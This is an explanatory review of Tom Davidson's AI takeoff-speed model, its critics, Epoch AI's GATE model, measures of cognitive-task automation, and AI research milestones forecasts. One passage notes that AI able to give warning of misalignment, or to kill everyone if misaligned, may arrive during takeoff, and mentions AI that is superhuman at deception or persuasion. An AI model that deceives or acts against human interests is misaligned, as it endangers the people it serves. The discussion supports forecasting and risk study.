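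The critic also questions the trade-off, because whatever slows takeoff may delay AGI in other ways. Practical obstacles could widen the gap and make it harder for AI to compensate for scarce human researchers. The critic models this by widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowering ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the option to offset a smaller training run with longer thinking. At that value of ρ, automating half the tasks multiplies research output by at most 3.5 instead of eight. Takeoff becomes slower and AGI arrives later, even though AGI requires the same compute. The trade-off holds if only the gap changes, but it can mislead forecasters who expect a slow takeoff for reasons that also weaken AI's contribution to research.

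A similar problem affects Davidson's claim that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. If AI quickly automated the easy tasks and then stalled for lack of good data, disappointed investors might withdraw. The model doesn't include such a fall in investment, because investment follows preset growth rates.

### Arguments for longer estimates

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the report and presented his criticisms to Davidson, gives five arguments for later dates. They mostly concern when full automation arrives, and a delay before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks doesn't lengthen takeoff.

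Duplicated research directly affects takeoff speed. In the model, doubling research effort doesn't double progress, because people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. Davidson's best guess raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling it yields about 1.6 times as much progress. Kannegieter expects much more waste, because rival companies and countries pursue the same goals and hype attracts uninformed investors. He cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for the exponent in machine learning. At 0.1, doubling the effort adds only 7% to progress, and the best-guess date for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. One reader objected that an AI that writes code for existing researchers makes each of them faster without adding more people working in parallel. This objection is good for the early part of takeoff but weaker once huge numbers of AI copies work side by side.

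Kannegieter also doubts that automation would raise output as much as the formula implies. Companies may adopt AI that does worse work than the people it replaces. For example, a bank that pays a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000 would make more profit from an algorithm that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary. Displaced workers may also fail to find equally productive jobs. If automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 1.5 instead of 2, less money is available for the next round of AI investment. Davidson agrees that delays in reassigning workers would slow progress, but thinks they matter less when AI takes over only parts of a job.

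The other three arguments concern data, reasoning and chips. Copyright lawsuits and large amounts of AI-written text could reduce the quality of training data, which the model leaves out. Davidson acknowledges the omission but says it could make takeoff either slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can produce more data. Kannegieter also argues that more computation would not teach models like those of 2020 to reason abstractly, and points to GPT-4's 33% score on a set of visual puzzles where people scored 91%. Newer models have made much of that evidence out of date. Finally, he estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, would set progress back by about 20 months. This would lengthen takeoff only if the disruption happened during it.

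### A model in which investors look ahead

*GATE (2025)*, an economic model from Epoch AI, keeps the effective FLOP gap but replaces the wake-up rule with an imaginary planner, who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, computing and research to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner anticipates automation and invests before AI has produced much, although building computing capacity quickly costs extra. AI can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training by using more computation when it runs. Davidson had tested a similar option in his simulation, where it brought AGI forward by about five years.

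*GATE* also avoids the problem with the thresholds, because raising the compute required for AGI doesn't lower the compute required for easier tasks. Above a starting threshold, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If that threshold is 10^32 operations and AGI requires 10^36, then 10^34 is enough for about half of the tasks not yet automated. If AGI requires 10^39, then 10^34 is enough for only two-sevenths of them.

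In the first results Epoch AI published with the model, investment in computing exceeds 10% of world GDP, and economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year. The gains appear over roughly a decade. Davidson's three years measure capability, not economic growth, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. Epoch warns against reading the results as precise predictions. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch considers unrealistic.

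Epoch AI later ran the model with investors who are uncertain about AI, research whose benefits partly go to others, and workers who can't easily switch tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. So the feedback between automation and investment doesn't depend on a planner with perfect foresight.

Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the model in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it was better than Davidson's model at representing how income from AI pays for new chip factories. He also thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, which he considered a fatal flaw. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median.

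### How the inputs have changed since 2023

Davidson's inputs now look slow. The table compares yearly growth in his original settings, before wake-up, with Epoch AI's data as of early 2025.

| Yearly growth | 2023 settings | Early 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 1.9 times | about 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | about 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 times | about 12 times |

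Cheaper computation accounts for the rest of the growth in effective compute. The largest discrepancy is in algorithms, and Davidson knew his figure was conservative. He assumed their efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific fields showed a doubling every one to two years. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the report, gives a faster rate for the previous decade, equivalent to a doubling about every nine months.

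Growth of 12 times a year is about 1.1 orders of magnitude, close to Redwood Research's estimate of 1.2. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes less than four years to cross even if AI contributes nothing to research, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple calculation. But spending can't keep rising this fast for long. In 2023 Davidson put investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that investment in computing had reached about 0.2% of world GDP by 2025, or roughly $200 billion. Some of the increase he expected after wake-up may already have happened, which would leave less room for a rapid increase during takeoff.

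One forecaster reran the Full Takeoff Model with the 2025 growth rates, and the date of full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. The forecaster then assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the compute needed for AGI from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32 and moved the date to late 2028. The time from wake-up to full automation changed much less, falling from about four years to two or three.

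## Whether the 20% and 100% points can be observed

No statistical office publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he knows of no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive tasks. He still expects his percentages to correspond to something meaningful in the real world, but he calls them metrics only in the sense that they quantify takeoff speed.

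Davidson estimated from the size of the AI market that AI had automated under 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023, though he did not know how reliable the market figures were. With its default settings, the Full Takeoff Model did not reach 1% until about 2029. Later estimates, based on ratings of what AI could do, tests on real work and customer spending, range from well under 1% to more than half.

### Ratings and tests of AI at work

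Exposure studies rate which job tasks AI could speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. They judged that it could for about 15% of tasks in US jobs with the model alone, and for 47% to 56% once developers had built software around it. Davidson allows a year for that kind of development, so the higher range is closer to what he means by "readily". But halving the time a task takes still leaves a person doing the rest, and Davidson counts a task as automated only if AI can replace everyone who does it.

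OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI on finished pieces of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and experts compared AI's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals soon after the benchmark came out, while AI's economic effects remained muted. The article attributes this gap to the format, because a benchmark needs self-contained tasks that evaluators can score quickly, and much real work is messier.

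The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. As of October 2025, the best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of them, and agents have improved a great deal since. This score is far lower than GDPval's, probably in large part because the tasks are bigger. An animated video or a set of architectural plans takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole project. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes only about 12% of projects. Davidson counts the smallest subtasks, so AI could score low on whole projects and still reach a much higher percentage on his measure, provided that firms can profitably use it for single steps.

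Fortune reported in April 2026 that an MIT study by Mertens and colleagues had tested 41 language models. By late 2025, about 65% of results were at least "minimally sufficient", meaning that a manager could use them without edits. The success rate never exceeded 50% at the study's highest standard. The researchers expected most models to reach 80% to 95% at the "minimally sufficient" standard by 2029.

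A 65% success rate does not mean that AI can automate 65% of tasks. Suppose an employee who earns $60 an hour takes an hour to do a task and 15 minutes to check an AI's nearly free attempt at it. If 35% of attempts fail and the employee redoes those by hand, the average cost falls from $60 to $36. The firm saves money by using AI but still needs the employee, so AI has not automated the task in Davidson's sense.

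Epoch AI's article also describes trials of AI on three parts of its author's job in early 2026. An AI-built copy of the *GATE* website gave wrong results, and an AI-written article had so many small errors that starting again seemed easier. An agent moving a finished article into a publishing system invented the footnotes. The author expected AI to have even odds of success on these tasks at dates between late 2027 and early 2029. However, each trial took 30 to 60 minutes, and Davidson's definition allows up to a year of engineering, so these failures do not show that AI could not readily do the tasks.

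### What customers pay

At $500 billion a year for each 1%, the 20% point corresponds to $10 trillion a year. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Their combined annual rate is $108 billion, or about 0.2% of cognitive tasks. Including Google and other developers would not bring the total near $10 trillion. The two companies' combined revenue is more than five times what it was a year earlier, whereas the data Davidson found in 2022 suggested that the value AI added was doubling about every two years.

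The calculation's weakness is that the price of AI differs from the pay it replaces. Customers buy AI partly because it costs less than a worker, and Davidson allowed that its effect on GDP might exceed its market size. If AI cost a tenth of what people earned for the same work, $108 billion of revenue would correspond to about 2% of cognitive tasks. At a hundredth, it would correspond to more than 20%. That last figure is hard to believe for current use, because replacing a fifth of the world's cognitive work should be obvious in economic statistics. Some revenue also comes from uses that don't replace workers, such as entertainment or helping people work faster.

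Revenue also leaves out uses that firms could adopt within a year but haven't yet, which count in full towards Davidson's percentage.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What Davidson's definition also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Time AI might save | Replacing workers at a profit, and weighting tasks by pay |
| GDPval | Quality of a self-contained piece of work | Fitting AI into messy work at a profit |
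| Remote Labor Index | Acceptable whole projects | Credit for subtasks, and a year for adjustment |
| MIT task study | Text output that needs no edits | Enough reliability to replace workers, and cognitive work beyond text |
| Revenue | What customers pay now | Uses firms could adopt within a year, valued at 2020 pay |

The ratings and tests also don't account for whether there are enough chips to run the AI copies that automation requires. None of these measures shows whether AI has passed the 20% point. The tests mostly measure whether AI can perform a task, and revenue measures how much people have chosen to use it. Davidson's percentage measures something between the two.

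### Objections to a fixed list of tasks

Even a complete survey of AI's abilities would compare them with the work people did in 2020. People who lose one task often take up another. The Epoch AI article suggests that if AI learns to write better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, their job will become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. AI could therefore reach 100% of the tasks of 2020 while people still earned a living from newer ones.

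Davidson accepts that the list of tasks is not really fixed and that AI will help create new ones. This is less of a problem if one general system reaches the 100% mark, because a system that matches professionals at everything they did in 2020 could probably learn their newer work too. The problem is larger if many specialised systems together reach 100%, and Davidson thinks his model fits that case better.

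AI may also do kinds of thinking that no person could do, and Davidson's percentage doesn't count this work. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* expects it to add significantly to world output before AI has automated all human cognitive work, and asks how hard it would be to include in the model.

The choice of base year also matters, because tasks lose economic weight once machines do them cheaply. The reviewer suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010, and gives machine translation as a task that may have looked artificially unimportant by the time of the report. Suppose software took over tasks that were worth 10% of pay in 2000 but only 1% in 2020. In 2020, AI would have been halfway to the 20% point under the older weights, but only a twentieth of the way under the newer ones. The older weights would make the 20% point earlier, so takeoff would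 look longer if the date of full automation stayed the same.

The reviewer also proposes starting the simulation in 2012 and comparing its output with the following ten years of AI progress. This would be a weak test, as the reviewer admits, because Davidson probably chose some of the parameters to fit those years. Re-running the model with other weights would show how much the length of takeoff depends on an arbitrary year, though it would not make the percentage easier to observe.

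### Danger before 100% and progress after it

The important moments for safety may fall between the two points. Davidson thinks AI that could give clear warning of misalignment will probably come after the 20% point, and AI that could kill everyone if misaligned will probably come before the 100% point. If, in a three-year takeoff, warnings become possible after one year and the dangerous systems arrive six months before the end, people have 18 months to respond instead of 36. They may have less, because a warning might not come as soon as it becomes possible.

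Davidson says his framework cannot directly predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or persuasion, or when it will gain situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). A forecaster would first have to guess what percentage of automation corresponds to each ability. The percentage can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that AI could multiply the world's cognitive output tenfold without making plans or understanding who holds power, and that such AI may be much less risky than AI that does both.

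The measure also stops at about the level of AGI, although in 2023 Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. He defined superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the labour going into AI software more than tenfold. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of algorithms about once a year, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less.

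Progress could slow if further improvements became much harder to find, or if researchers had to wait for expensive experiments and training runs lasting several months. If AGI took very little computation to train, there might also be too few chips to run a large AI workforce at first. Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI. If so, leaving out the stage from AGI to superintelligence matters little when takeoff lasts ten years, but could omit half of the transition when takeoff lasts one year.

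### Milestones in AI research

Other forecasters have chosen milestones inside AI companies, where staff can observe much of the evidence directly. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo works, uses an early milestone called the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's December 2025 model forecasts the time from that milestone to superintelligence, which requires AI to outperform the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this interval would be less than one year and a 60% chance that it would be less than three years.

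A company can track how much of its coding AI does far more easily than anyone can survey the world's cognitive work. The exact milestone is still hard to identify, because it depends on a choice between engineers and AI that no company has to make. The interval covers the period after AGI that Davidson's measure omits, but we can learn little from it about the rest of the economy. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which could speed up the later stages.

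By November 2026 the group had more direct evidence from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

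The update's forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This resembles Davidson's AGI but sets a higher standard, since the AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, not just match a professional. The forecasts depend heavily on an estimate for one company, and the group calls its explanation of why its earlier model was wrong highly preliminary.

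METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, keeps a percentage but applies it only to AI research and development. It assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so fast that people's work on the rest sets the pace:

speed-up of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

Automating half the tasks therefore doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of these tasks by January 2026, which would put AI research past 20% automation. But those figures are educated guesses, and Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the wider economy. The 2032 forecast was also made before METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

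In principle, researchers could infer the share of tasks automated from a measured speed-up, but the speed-up is hard to measure reliably. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

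100% is also an awkward end point in METR's model, because the share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. On the model's assumptions, going from 20% to 99% of AI research tasks takes about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1.5 to 4. A survey could easily miss that increase of 0.9 percentage points, yet it raises the maximum speed-up from 100 times to 1,000 times. The model does not treat research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, as a separate ability, and it does not forecast progress from superhuman researchers to superintelligence.

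Davidson's work since 2025 also starts from AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens once AI can fully automate AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden define this milestone as the point when AI could supply, for each person on a company's research staff, 30 substitutes of the same ability that think 30 times as fast. This starting point is more specific than 20% of the world's cognitive work, but it comes after the years of partial automation that Davidson designed his earlier measure to capture.

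Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date of full automation from the speed of progress afterwards. METR's estimate moved him strongly towards an earlier date, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI's improvements to itself keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. The pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled although growth in training compute had not sped up, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without more chips. A shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the explosion "could still go either way", and he is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project seems to be.
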